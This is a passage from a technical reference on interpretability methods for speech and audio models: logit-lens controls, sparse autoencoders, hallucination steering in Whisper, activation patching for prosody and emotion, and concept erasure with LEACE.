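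Such examples are easy to find when there are many layers and positions to search, and the written question and answer options can also suggest words. Fan and colleagues therefore developed a waveform-swap control. For 140 clips with four answer options each, they kept the text the same and replaced the sound with either silence or another clip of the same category. For each option, they took the best rank of its first token across all audio positions and a band of layers. They counted the option with the best rank as the lens's answer. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

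| Layers | Real clip | Silence | Other clip | Real minus silence | Real minus other clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| early | 41.0% | 38.0% | 31.8% | 3.0 | 9.2 |
| middle (17–38) | 40.0% | 21.8% | 32.2% | 18.2 | 7.8 |
| late | 48.9% | 34.7% | 26.3% | 14.2 | 22.6 |

In the middle layers, both differences are statistically significant, so the sound affects which answer the lens finds. In a second model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the gap between real audio and silence also grew from the early to the middle layers.

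The evidence that the middle layers are special is weaker. The score with real audio is about the same there as in the early layers, and the gap grows because the score with silence falls. Silent clips also had fewer audio positions, which gave each option fewer chances to reach a good rank. Fan and colleagues consider the comparison with another clip better matched, and in that comparison the gap is largest in the late layers.

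The 38% for silence in the early layers is also puzzling. Fan and colleagues attribute it to the printed text, but that text comes after the audio, so causal attention rules this out. The lens itself is a more likely source. It may give common words higher scores, and the correct answers may be more common words than the wrong ones.

The typical result is also much less clear than the Nixon example. With real audio, the median rank of the correct answer was 2,297 out of 152,064 tokens, compared with 5,040 for another clip and 26,241 for silence. The sound moves the right word far up the list, but usually not far enough to appear among the top few tokens.

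Fan and colleagues also checked whether the model uses the states at the audio positions. They took ten clips that the model answered correctly only when it had the sound, and copied those states from the run with sound into a run without it. Copying the early-layer states restored the right answer for all ten clips, and copying the middle-layer states restored it for nine. Copying the late-layer states restored none, although the lens scored highest in those layers. By that depth, the text positions have probably already received the relevant information from the audio positions.

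## Sparse autoencoders: splitting hidden states into features

A lens describes hidden states in words or letters, which are poorly suited to laughter or the end of a pause, and a probe would need labels for such events. A sparse autoencoder is a small network, trained without labels, that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The analyst then works out what each direction represents. Researchers call these directions features, although they need not match the phonological features of linguistics.

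### Three properties in two dimensions

The main reason for using such a dictionary is superposition, the idea that a model stores more properties than its hidden states have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a hidden state with two coordinates has to record three sounds: laughter, a sneeze and an alarm. No more than two directions in a plane can be orthogonal, so the model spaces three vectors of length one evenly, 120 degrees apart:

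$$f_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt 3}{2}\right), \qquad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt 3}{2}\right)$$

The hidden state is the sum of the vectors for the sounds that are present. An analyst reads each sound by taking the dot product of the state with that sound's vector:

| Sounds present | Hidden state | Laughter | Sneeze | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| laughter | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
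| sneeze | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| laughter and sneeze | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one sound is present, the false readings are negative, so setting negative numbers to zero removes them. When laughter and a sneeze coincide, both readings drop to half their correct value. When all three sounds occur together, their vectors cancel and the information is lost. Researchers call these errors interference.

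Interference does little harm when the properties are rare. If each of three sounds occurs independently in 5% of frames, two or more coincide in only 0.7% of frames. If each occurred in half of all frames, two or more would coincide in 50% of frames.

Superposition is still a hypothesis for large models. Barez and colleagues point out that the usual evidence for it, single units that respond to several unrelated things, has other possible explanations. Sparse autoencoders can also find interpretable features where there is no superposition, so their success does not prove that superposition exists.

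### Encoder, decoder and sparsity rule

The encoder computes a strength $z_j$ for each of $m$ features, and the decoder adds up the features' directions $d_j$ in proportion to these strengths:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(h\,W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\, d_j$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the directions $d_j$ are the rows of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$. Usually $m$ is several times the width of the hidden state. Training minimises

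$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} z_j.$$

The squared distance is the reconstruction loss. The sum of strengths, called the L1 penalty, discourages using many features at once. Each direction must have length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without making the code sparser, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate.

The L1 penalty also makes the strengths too small. If a hidden state contains a single feature with true strength $a$, training minimises $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, and the best value is $z = a - \lambda/2$. Top-k autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and instead keeping the $k$ largest strengths in each frame and setting the rest to zero. The batch top-k version keeps the $Bk$ largest strengths across a batch of $B$ frames, so a complicated frame can have more active features than a silent one.

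In the example, an autoencoder that uses the three true directions in its encoder and decoder reconstructs any single sound exactly. When laughter and a sneeze occur together, it outputs only half of each, so the squared error is a quarter of the state's squared length. Strengths of 1, 1 and 0 would reconstruct this pair perfectly, and other encoder weights can produce them. However, no encoder weights give the right strengths for all three pairs and all three single sounds.

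### Training on frames and labelling features

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on every encoder layer of HuBERT Base and Whisper-small. Both models have 12 encoder layers of width 768. The autoencoders used batch top-k with $k$ = 50 and had 6,144 features, eight for each dimension of the hidden state. Each autoencoder was trained for 200,000 steps of 2,500 frames, a total of 500 million frames or nearly 2,800 hours of audio.

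Neighbouring frames are similar, which causes problems when training sparse autoencoders, as it does for probes. A batch of 2,500 consecutive frames would cover only 50 seconds of audio and perhaps a handful of voices. Aparin and colleagues therefore stored 250,000 hidden states (83 minutes of audio) in a buffer and drew each batch from it at random.

To label a feature, an analyst runs the trained autoencoder on new recordings, sorts the frames by the feature's strength, and looks for what the strongest ones have in common. In text, one can simply read the words around each token. A 25-millisecond frame is too short to recognise by ear, and a feature may stay active for a few frames of a vowel or a whole second of laughter. Aparin and colleagues used several aids:

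- They averaged one-second spectrograms centred on the active frames. This revealed two features in layer 11 of HuBERT that mark the beginning and the end of speech.
- They joined active frames into two-second clips, had a captioning model describe them, and had a language model merge the captions into one label. This worked for alarms and birdsong, but for a feature that responds to "ba" the label was "a man is speaking".
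- They compared active frames with forced alignments and gave a feature a phoneme label if more than half of its frames belonged to that phoneme.

At least one active feature had the correct phoneme label in 92% of frames for Whisper's last layer and 89% for HuBERT's. This criterion is lenient because many features are active at once. If 50 active features were labeled at random from 39 phonemes, at least one label would be correct in 73% of frames.

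Because a feature can be active for only part of a recording, its frequency also depends on whether frames or recordings are counted. A feature active in 1% of frames can still occur in nearly every recording. Counted by recordings, about 20–28% of Whisper's features were specific to music, compared with at most 13% for speech. But 45% of the autoencoders' training frames were music, so the difference may partly reflect how the autoencoders divided up their dictionaries.

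### Stability, concepts and brain signals in AudioSAE

To test stability, Aparin and colleagues trained a second set of autoencoders on HuBERT from a different random seed. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of frames in which two features are active, the features match if

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} > 0.5.$$

The table gives the share of features that have a match in the other autoencoder:

| Test recordings | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
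|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| speech | 7% | 29% | 48% | 70% | 51% |
| music | 6% | 25% | 41% | 55% | 37% |
| environmental sounds | 7% | 23% | 37% | 44% | 30% |

According to the abstract, over half of the features are stable across seeds, but on speech this holds only for layers 10 and 12. In layer 1, almost every feature depends on the seed. Across models, at most 3% of HuBERT's features had a match in Whisper.

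Some features correspond to a recognisable sound. One in layer 4 of HuBERT detected whispering with an F1 score of 0.6, and both models had features for laughter, sighs and sneezes. No single feature reliably detected breathing or animal sounds.

Broader properties involve many features. For two-way distinctions such as speaker gender, the best 10–150 features contained most of the information that a classifier could use. Accent and emotion required 500–3,000 features. Removing such information took about 2,000 features, a third of the dictionary.

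Aparin and colleagues also tried to erase one spoken letter. Using recordings of five people reading the English alphabet aloud, they removed the features that best distinguished "A" from the other vowels. Once they had removed 1,152 features (19%), a classifier could hardly recognise "A", but it still recognised the other vowels well until they had removed more than 27%. The features therefore separate the vowels to some extent. In text models, however, removing a few tens of features can erase a concept, so these autoencoders are far from having one feature per speech sound.

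The last experiment compared features with electrical brain activity in 19 people listening to audiobooks. For a feature with strength $s(t)$ and a signal $r(t)$ from one electrode at the back of the head, they fitted

$$r(t) = \sum_{\tau} w(\tau)\, s(t - \tau) + \varepsilon(t).$$

A weight $w(\tau)$ that differs reliably from zero means that the signal follows the feature after a delay of $\tau$. Some features had such weights at delays between 0 and 500 milliseconds, and many of them responded to particular vowels. This is weak evidence that the model and the brain process speech alike, because vowels are loud and brain activity also follows loudness. Stronger evidence would require the features to predict the signal better than the recording's loudness does.

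### Phone-like units in HuBERT

Parra (2025), in *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models*, used a simpler design to look for speech sounds. The study took the output of the last feed-forward block of HuBERT Large for 762,438 frames from TIMIT and trained an autoencoder with 4,096 features and an L1 penalty. It set the penalty's strength so that about 3% of the features (about 120) would be active in a frame.

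Parra examined the features whose strength varied most. They were active in short bursts rather than at random times. Four responded most to affricates, such as the "ch" in "church". Others responded more to stops, such as [b] and [t], than to vowels. Three were active for every class of sound. Clustering the frames by their features also produced a few groups dominated by silence, vowels or stops.

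These units are only loosely phone-like, since the comparison uses broad classes and average strengths rather than detection accuracy for single phones. The HuBERT model had also been fine-tuned on transcripts, so the features may partly result from learning to spell. A comparison with the network's own units would help, because a post published by Mozilla reports that single feed-forward units in the smallest Whisper model already correspond well to interpretable features, although they also respond to unrelated things.

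### Detecting and reducing Whisper's hallucinations

Whisper sometimes transcribes noise or music as fluent speech. *AudioSAE* trained a classifier to predict these errors from the features and picked the 100 features with the largest weights. It then lowered the strengths of features that predicted an error, raised those of features that predicted its absence, and replaced the last encoder layer's hidden states with the decoded result. The share of non-speech recordings that Whisper treated as speech fell from 37% to about 12%, while the word error rate on clean speech rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. Changing the strengths three times as much nearly eliminated the false detections but raised the word error rate to 98.4%.

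*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with ordinary steering, which adds a difference-of-means vector to the hidden states. The researchers first trained linear classifiers to predict hallucinations on non-speech recordings and scored them by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For Whisper small, the AUC averaged over layers was 0.76 with ordinary hidden states and 0.74 with sparse features. For large-v3, it was 0.77 with hidden states and 0.80 with sparse features. Classifiers that used only the best 50–100 features did about as well as those that used all of them.

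The difference was much larger for steering:

| Model and steering | Hallucination rate | Word errors, clean English | Word errors, harder English | Character errors, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, none | 72.6% | 3.5% | 10.3% | 22.0% |
| Small, ordinary, last layer | 65.6% | 3.5% | 8.8% | 32.3% |
| Small, ordinary, layers 6, 9 and 12 | 40.6% | 5.0% | 10.8% | 62.4% |
| Small, 25 sparse features, last layer | 14.1% | 4.5% | 11.3% | 79.0% |
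| Large-v3, none | 86.9% | 2.1% | 4.0% | 9.3% |
| Large-v3, ordinary, last layer | 82.4% | 4.1% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| Large-v3, 10 sparse features, last layer | 29.0% | 2.4% | 4.9% | 42.9% |

On English, steering with sparse features removed far more hallucinations for a similar or smaller loss of accuracy, but on Chinese it made the transcripts nearly useless. Part of this damage comes from the reconstruction alone, since inserting the autoencoder into Whisper small without steering raised the Chinese error rate from 22.0% to 30.4%, averaged over layers. Aparin and colleagues suggest that the cause is a lack of Chinese speech in the autoencoder's training data.

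The formula for the method makes its advantage less mysterious. Let $\bar z$ contain the average strength of each feature, and let $s$ be −1 for features to lower, 1 for features to raise and 0 for the rest. The steered state is

$$(z + \alpha\, s \odot \bar z)\,W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}} = \hat h + \alpha\,(s \odot \bar z)\,W_{\text{dec}}.$$

Steering with sparse features adds the same vector to every frame, so it is ordinary steering with a different vector, applied to the reconstruction $\hat h$ instead of the original state $h$. Its success must come from the vector's direction and length or from the reconstruction. Adding the same vector to the original states would show which, and might avoid some of the damage to Chinese.

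The hallucination rate can fall because steering has left the hidden states meaningless. The rate is the share of non-speech recordings whose transcripts would pass Whisper's own filter, which uses the predicted probability of silence and the average confidence in the words. Nobody has to read the transcripts to compute it. Steering at layer 1 of Whisper small lowered the rate to 0.9%, but the word error rate on clean English was 124%.

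Fine-tuning still did better than steering with sparse features. Calm-Whisper, an earlier method that retrains a few attention heads in large-v3's decoder, reduced the hallucination rate on a collection of city noises from 96.0% to 15.5%, with a word error rate of 2.2% on clean speech. Steering the last layer with sparse features reduced the hallucination rate to 30.7%, with a word error rate of 2.4%. Steering layer 26 as well lowered the hallucination rate to 19.9% but raised the word error rate to 3.7%.

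### Different seeds and dictionary sizes

The instability in HuBERT's lower layers also occurs in text models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that autoencoders with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features when trained from different seeds. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, but not a list of the features the model uses.

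In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared in the other runs, treating a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 as a match. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

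The unstable features also lay in roughly the same subspace in every run. If several properties share a plane, many sets of directions in that plane reconstruct the hidden states about equally well, so training with different seeds can produce different sets. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 true features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in one plane. The features in general directions reappeared almost every time, while those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. A claim about the subspace can therefore be reliable even if the individual features found in it change from run to run.

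More training reduced the share of unstable features in GPT-2 until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. With the L1 penalty, almost no features were unstable (0.3%), but the autoencoder explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise warns that autoencoders can behave alike without having reproducible features.

In a larger dictionary, one feature often splits into several narrower ones. A related problem, which Barez and colleagues call absorption, results from the sparsity penalty. Suppose [b] adds two orthogonal directions to the hidden state, one for voicing and one specific to [b], each with strength 1. The L1 penalty is $2\lambda$ for two separate features. A single feature that points along the sum of the two directions needs a strength of $\sqrt 2$, so its penalty is only $1.41\lambda$. The voicing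 feature then stays inactive for [b], and an analyst who relied on it would miss a voiced consonant. Comparing the feature with a linear probe for voicing would reveal the gap.

In *AudioSAE*, dictionaries with 8 and 32 features per hidden-state dimension reconstructed the hidden states about equally well, so reconstruction error does not determine the right dictionary size.

### What reconstruction loses and what it fails to prove

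A sparse autoencoder can lose information when few features are active at a time. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on audio codecs, networks that compress sound. They trained one classifier to tell American from British accents using a codec's original vectors and another using sparse features. When the number of active features was 5% of the vector's width, the classifier using sparse features had an F1 score 16 to 20 points lower for one version of EnCodec and 3 to 10 points lower for three other codecs. EnCodec's vectors have only 128 dimensions, so its autoencoder could use seven features at a time, while two of the others could use 52. The gap nearly closed when the number of active features reached 25% of the vector's width.

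Less extreme settings preserve more information. In *AudioSAE*, classifiers for accent, gender and emotion performed no worse on reconstructions than on the original states. *Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable* (2025) also found that sparse features retained information about singing technique.

An autoencoder can reconstruct its input well without finding the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional data from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. All four types of autoencoder they tested explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them, including the batch top-k type used in *AudioSAE*, recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common, while ordinary top-k recovered 43%.

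Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on text models while keeping each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normally trained ones, and 0.73 for targeted edits of facts, compared with 0.72. The constraint still allows a direction of length 1 to have a learned component of length up to 0.6. When the directions were fixed at their random starting points, the explained variance dropped from 0.85 to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the usual scores, not of sparse autoencoders themselves.

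A similar problem arises with untrained networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that autoencoders often got similar interpretability and reconstruction scores on trained text models and on ones with random weights. The share of stable features distinguishes the two better. It fell sharply when Gerasimov and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with a copy that had random weights, although automatic labels could still look convincing.

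Neither *AudioSAE* nor Parra's study reports results for an untrained speech model. This comparison is especially important for sound because silence, vowels and bursts of noise already differ in the spectrum, so features that separate them could appear even in an untrained encoder. In *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues report a related problem in seven audio encoders. Sparse networks that predicted one layer from another explained up to 99.8% of the variance, but this accuracy did not make their features interpretable.

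### When a probe is the better tool

A probe is simpler than a sparse autoencoder, and often at least as accurate, when the analyst already knows which property to look for. Aparin and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison on text models in which sparse features did no better than linear probes on several classification tasks. Sparse features also had no consistent advantage in the hallucination classifiers for Whisper, where they were slightly worse in one model and slightly better in the other. Barez and colleagues recommend supervised methods for known concepts and sparse autoencoders for exploration. *AudioSAE*, for example, reports alarm and birdsong features that an analyst would have had no reason to probe for, because the datasets had no labels for them.

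## Interventions: testing whether the model uses what can be read

Probes, lenses and sparse autoencoders can show that a hidden state encodes a property, but the model might give the same output without that information. To test whether the model uses it, researchers edit activations while the model runs and measure how the output changes.

### Four kinds of edit

Let $a$ be any activation in the model, such as the output of an attention head, and let $h$ be a hidden state. Most experiments use one of four edits:

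| Edit | Formula | What a change in the output supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | $\tilde a = 0$, or $\tilde a = \bar a$ (the average) | The component was necessary for the original output |
| Activation patching | $\tilde a = a(x_{\text{ref}})$, recorded on another input | The difference between the two activations is sufficient to change the output |
| Adding a direction | $\tilde h = h + \alpha d$ | Moving along $d$ is sufficient to change the output |
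| Concept erasure | $\tilde h = h - (h - \mu)P$ | The information that $P$ removes was necessary |

In the last row, $\mu$ is the average hidden state and $P$ is a projection onto the directions that contain the concept.

Components can duplicate each other, which limits what these edits can prove. Suppose a recogniser writes the silent "s" of "livres" if either of two heads copies the plural from "les". Ablating one head changes nothing, so a researcher who tested the heads one at a time would call neither necessary. Patching either head from a plural sentence into a singular one would add the "s", so each is sufficient. If the recogniser needed both heads at once, ablating either would remove the "s", but patching only one would not add it.

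An edit can also push a model into states that never occur in normal use. If a head's output along some direction always lies between 4 and 6, setting it to zero gives the later blocks a value that no recording would produce. They may then fail because the value is abnormal, not because they lack information. Setting the output to its average, 5, is safer. Adding a large multiple of a direction carries the same risk. *HaloProbe* (2026), a study of a model that describes images, reports that editing attention weights more than doubled the length of the longest repeated passage in the captions. Researchers therefore need a control edit of similar size, such as one along a random direction, to separate the effect of the property from that of the disturbance.

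### Prosody missing from the answer

Peng and Nuchged's study of prosody combines several of these edits with probes and a lens. They tested four audio-language models on one set of questions and statements (IViE) and two sets of emotional speech (CREMA-D and VESUS). They excluded one model's results on CREMA-D because it had trained on that dataset, which left eleven pairs of model and dataset.

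To measure how far a model uses prosody, they compared three conditions. The model received the audio, the transcript alone, or the transcript with a written cue such as "asking a question". With $R$ for recall, for instance the share of questions that the model labels as questions,

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{R_{\text{audio}} - R_{\text{transcript}}}{R_{\text{cue}} - R_{\text{transcript}}}.$$

| Model | Intonation, usable bits (of 1) | Intonation, recovery | CREMA-D, recovery | VESUS, recovery |
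|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.32 | 36% | 48% | 24% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.41 | 31% | 23% | 16% |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 0.23 | 30% | 92% | 43% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 1.00 | 0% | left out | 59% |

Peng and Nuchged classify seven combinations as underuse: all four models on intonation, Qwen2.5-Omni on CREMA-D, and Audio-Flamingo-3 and DeSTA2.5 on VESUS. DeSTA2.5 on intonation is the extreme case. A linear probe on its late hidden states separated questions from statements perfectly, but the model answered "statement" for every clip unless the cue was written out. The maximum of 0.41 bits given at the start of this reference applies only to the other three models.

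For those three, the verdict depends on the choice of measure. The logit lens ranked questions above statements with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.83, which passes the study's threshold of 0.75. Peng and Nuchged note that the information in bits is much lower than these scores suggest. In fact, the two measures are compatible. If the scores of both classes follow normal distributions with equal spread, and $\delta$ is the distance between their means in standard deviations, then

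$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\delta/\sqrt{2}\right), \qquad \text{best accuracy} = \Phi(\delta/2),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.83 gives $\delta$ = 1.35, a best accuracy of 75% and about 0.27 bits. Intonation is thus only moderately readable in these models. For Audio-Flamingo-3, the confidence interval of the information estimate even includes zero.

The words may also explain part of the signal. The intonation set has only three sentence pairs, and in one of them the statement begins with "We live" and the question with "You live". A reader that recognised this pronoun and guessed on the other two pairs would get 0.33 bits and an AUC of 0.78, almost as much as the three models show. The pronoun can't account for DeSTA2.5's full bit. Repeating the analysis on the two pairs with identical wording would show whether it contributes to the three models'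 scores.

### Pushing the answer towards the right class

Peng and Nuchged then took the difference between the class means, $d = \mu^+ - \mu^-$, scaled it by $\alpha$, and added it to the hidden state at the position where the model starts its answer. They split emotion into happy–sad and neutral–angry, which gave eighteen combinations of model and contrast. The log-odds of the expected answer rose with $\alpha$ in all eighteen, with slopes from 0.29 for DeSTA2.5 on intonation to 3.20 for Audio-Flamingo-3 on happy–sad.

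The eighteen-out-of-eighteen result is weaker evidence than it seems. The study edited each model near the top (layer 26 of 28 in Qwen2.5-Omni), at or near the layer where the lens separated the classes best. As in the earlier check on a recogniser's output layer, and leaving normalisation aside, the edit changes the difference between two answer scores by $\alpha\, d\,(w_+ - w_-)$, where $w_+$ and $w_-$ are the output weights of the two answers. This product is positive whenever the lens gives the positive class a higher average score. The sign of the effect therefore follows from the lens result, unless the last few layers reverse it. The study reports no comparison with random directions. Patching at layer 1 had almost no effect, but this is a weak control, because little information about the audio could have reached the answer position by then.

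The activation patching experiment replaced the state at the answer position with one from the same speaker's recording of the opposite class. All 36 average shifts in log-odds had the predicted sign. A patch this close to the output should nearly reproduce the other recording's answer scores, so the shift roughly measures how much the two recordings' scores already differ. This suggests that the models respond to prosody, though often not enough to change the answer. In DeSTA2.5, patching moved the log-odds by 7.15 towards "question" and by 7.60 in the other direction. The model still always answers "statement", so it seems to have a strong bias towards that answer that even a difference of this size does not overcome.

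If the last layers are roughly linear, adding $d$ once should have the same average effect as patching. On intonation, the two effects are close for Qwen2.5-Omni (1.34 against 1.15) and Phi-4 (1.84 against 1.69), but in DeSTA2.5 the effect of patching is about 25 times larger. Adding $d$ never made DeSTA2.5 answer "question", even at $\alpha$ = 8. Peng and Nuchged point to the small slope, but this doesn't explain why the slope is so small. The path to the answer may be highly nonlinear in this model, or the vector may contain an error.

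The sparse version of the experiment gave a very different result for DeSTA2.5, which recognised every question at $\alpha$ = 1. Peng and Nuchged trained a sparse autoencoder for each model and ranked its features by strength times the derivative of the answer's log-odds. In each combination, 33 to 102 features covered 95% of the total, out of at least 24,576. Shifting only these features towards the positive class raised recall to 99–100% in 17 of 18 combinations and to 78% in the other, Phi-4 on neutral and angry speech in VESUS.

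A small set of features is therefore sufficient to change the answer. But the ranking selects features for their influence on this same answer, so shifting them was almost certain to change it. Features selected for an unrelated contrast would be a useful control. In Qwen2.5-Omni, reconstructing the states alone also raised recall for questions from 13.8% to 46.5%, before any features were shifted.

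The edit adds the same vector to every clip, so it works much like a lower threshold for answering "question". A recall of 100% therefore does not mean that the model distinguishes questions from statements. Peng and Nuchged acknowledge that strong edits also push some clips of the wrong class over the boundary, and call this a directional bias. Under the normal distributions above, with an AUC of 0.83, a threshold low enough to catch 99% of questions would also classify 84% of statements as questions. The sweeps give recall only for the positive class, so the actual false-positive rate is unknown. Phi-4 needed $\alpha$ = 5 to recognise every question. This moves each state by five times the distance between the average statement and the average question, or about half the typical length of the state.

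### Emotion inside and outside the answer scores

A model can fail to express an emotion because it weighs its answer scores badly or because the scores contain too little information. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, tested for both in five audio-language models and two sets of emotional speech. On average, the models named the right emotion 47.4% of the time, while a linear probe on the same hidden state was right 75.2% of the time. They divided the gap into three parts:

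$$A_{\text{state}} - A_{\text{gen}} = (A_{\text{opt}} - A_{\text{gen}}) + (A_{\text{aff}} - A_{\text{opt}}) + (A_{\text{state}} - A_{\text{aff}})$$

$A_{\text{gen}}$ is the accuracy of the generated answer and $A_{\text{opt}}$ that of the option with the highest score. $A_{\text{aff}}$ comes from a classifier trained on the differences between the four option scores, and $A_{\text{state}}$ from the probe on the whole state. The first difference was practically zero everywhere. The table shows three models on CREMA-D:

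| Model | Generated answer | Classifier on option scores | Probe on whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 70.3% | 90.0% | 95.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 52.7% | 73.3% | 87.1% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 27.9% | 35.4% | 72.2% |

Qwen2-Audio mostly weighs its scores badly, whereas Phi-4's scores contain little of the emotion information in its hidden state.

Bad weighing is partly curable without labels. If $\hat p_k$ is the average probability that a model gives option $k$ over many recordings, and $g$ is the geometric mean of the four averages, one can add

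$$b_k = \log \frac{g}{\hat p_k}, \qquad g = \left(\hat p_1\, \hat p_2\, \hat p_3\, \hat p_4\right)^{1/4}$$

to that option's score, so that habitual favourites lose their advantage. The correction assumes that the four emotions are about equally common. It improved accuracy in all ten combinations, by 1.0 to 13.9 percentage points. DeSTA2.5 was not part of this study, but a habitual preference would explain why it always answers "statement", and the same correction would be a cheap test of that idea.

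To find out whether the models use information outside the answer scores, Peng and Nuchged patched a subspace instead of the whole state. The receiver $h_r$ and the donor $h_d$ came from recordings with the same speaker and words but different emotions:

$$\tilde h_r = h_r + (h_d - h_r)\,P_S$$

$P_S$ projects onto a four-dimensional subspace $S$. The first choice of $S$ contained the output weights of the four options. The second contained the four directions outside those weights that were most useful to an emotion probe, and the control contained four random directions outside them. Patching the first subspace changed 1.8 to 36.3 percentage points more of the answers than patching the control did. Patching the second changed at most 2.1 points more than the control, although a probe could read emotion from such directions in new speakers.

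Part of this contrast follows from the geometry. The output weights act directly on the first subspace, while a change outside it has to pass through the remaining layers to have any effect, and the patch came late in the network. The experiment on depth is therefore more informative. In Qwen2-Audio on CREMA-D, patching the outside directions at layer 20 made the answer match the donor's emotion about as often as patching the output-weight directions there. The effect faded at later layers. Even at layer 20, the patch usually moved the scores too little to change the answer. A property that appears unused near the output may therefore have influenced the answer at an earlier layer, though this depth profile covers only one model and one set of recordings.

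### Erasing a property

Adding a direction tests sufficiency. To test necessity, researchers remove a property and check whether performance suffers. An older method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier with weights $w$, removes the direction it uses, and repeats this until no classifier succeeds:

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{h\,w}{\|w\|^2}\,w^\top$$

In the earlier example, voicing shifts only the first of two coordinates, by 1, and unrelated variation has variance 1 in each coordinate and a correlation of 0.8 between them. The classifier's weights are proportional to $(1, -0.8)$. Removing that direction leaves the class means 0.62 apart, so a second round is necessary, and it deletes everything that is left. Mean projection instead removes the direction of the difference between the class means, which here sets the first coordinate to zero and keeps the second.

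LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) changes the hidden states as little as possible. With $W = \Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the hidden states, it computes

$$\tilde h = h - (h - \mu)\,W U U^\top W^{-1}.$$

Multiplying by $W$ makes the coordinates uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. The columns of $U$ are orthogonal unit vectors that span the covariance between the transformed states and the labels. In the example, LEACE replaces the first coordinate with 0.8 times the second, which is the best guess that does not depend on voicing. When the classes are equally common, the average squared change is 0.61, compared with 1.25 for mean projection. After LEACE, no linear classifier can beat a constant guess on the data used to fit the projection.

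*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compares the methods on the text model BERT by removing grammatical properties and measuring how often the model still predicts the right word. Before the edit, BERT predicted the right word 94.1% of the time.

| Property removed | Iterative projection | Same number of random directions | LEACE | Same number of random directions |
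|---|---|---|---|---|
| grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

In the first two rows, removing random directions did more damage than iterative projection, so the drop it caused is not evidence that BERT needs grammar. Iterative projection had removed 779 and 765 directions, about as many as the standard BERT model has dimensions. LEACE removed 41 and 45 and always did more damage than its control. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also put the correct labels back into the edited states. Accuracy returned to about 97% after LEACE, which suggests that the loss came from the missing property.

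LEACE's guarantee does not cover new data or nonlinear readers. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) applied LEACE to HuBERT in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* and could still read some of the erased information in new data. A nonlinear reader may recover far more. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that a classifier predicted a binary attribute of texts with 88.0% accuracy before LEACE and 84.5% after it.

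A model can also encode the same property in more than one subspace. Naowarat and colleagues found a subspace of BERT's hidden states that contained all the linearly readable information about gender, but much of that information was also readable outside it. If a researcher erased only this subspace and nothing changed, the model could still be using gender information from outside it. The same caution applies to *ACES* (2026), in which projecting an accent subspace out of a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser did not reduce the differences in accuracy between accents.

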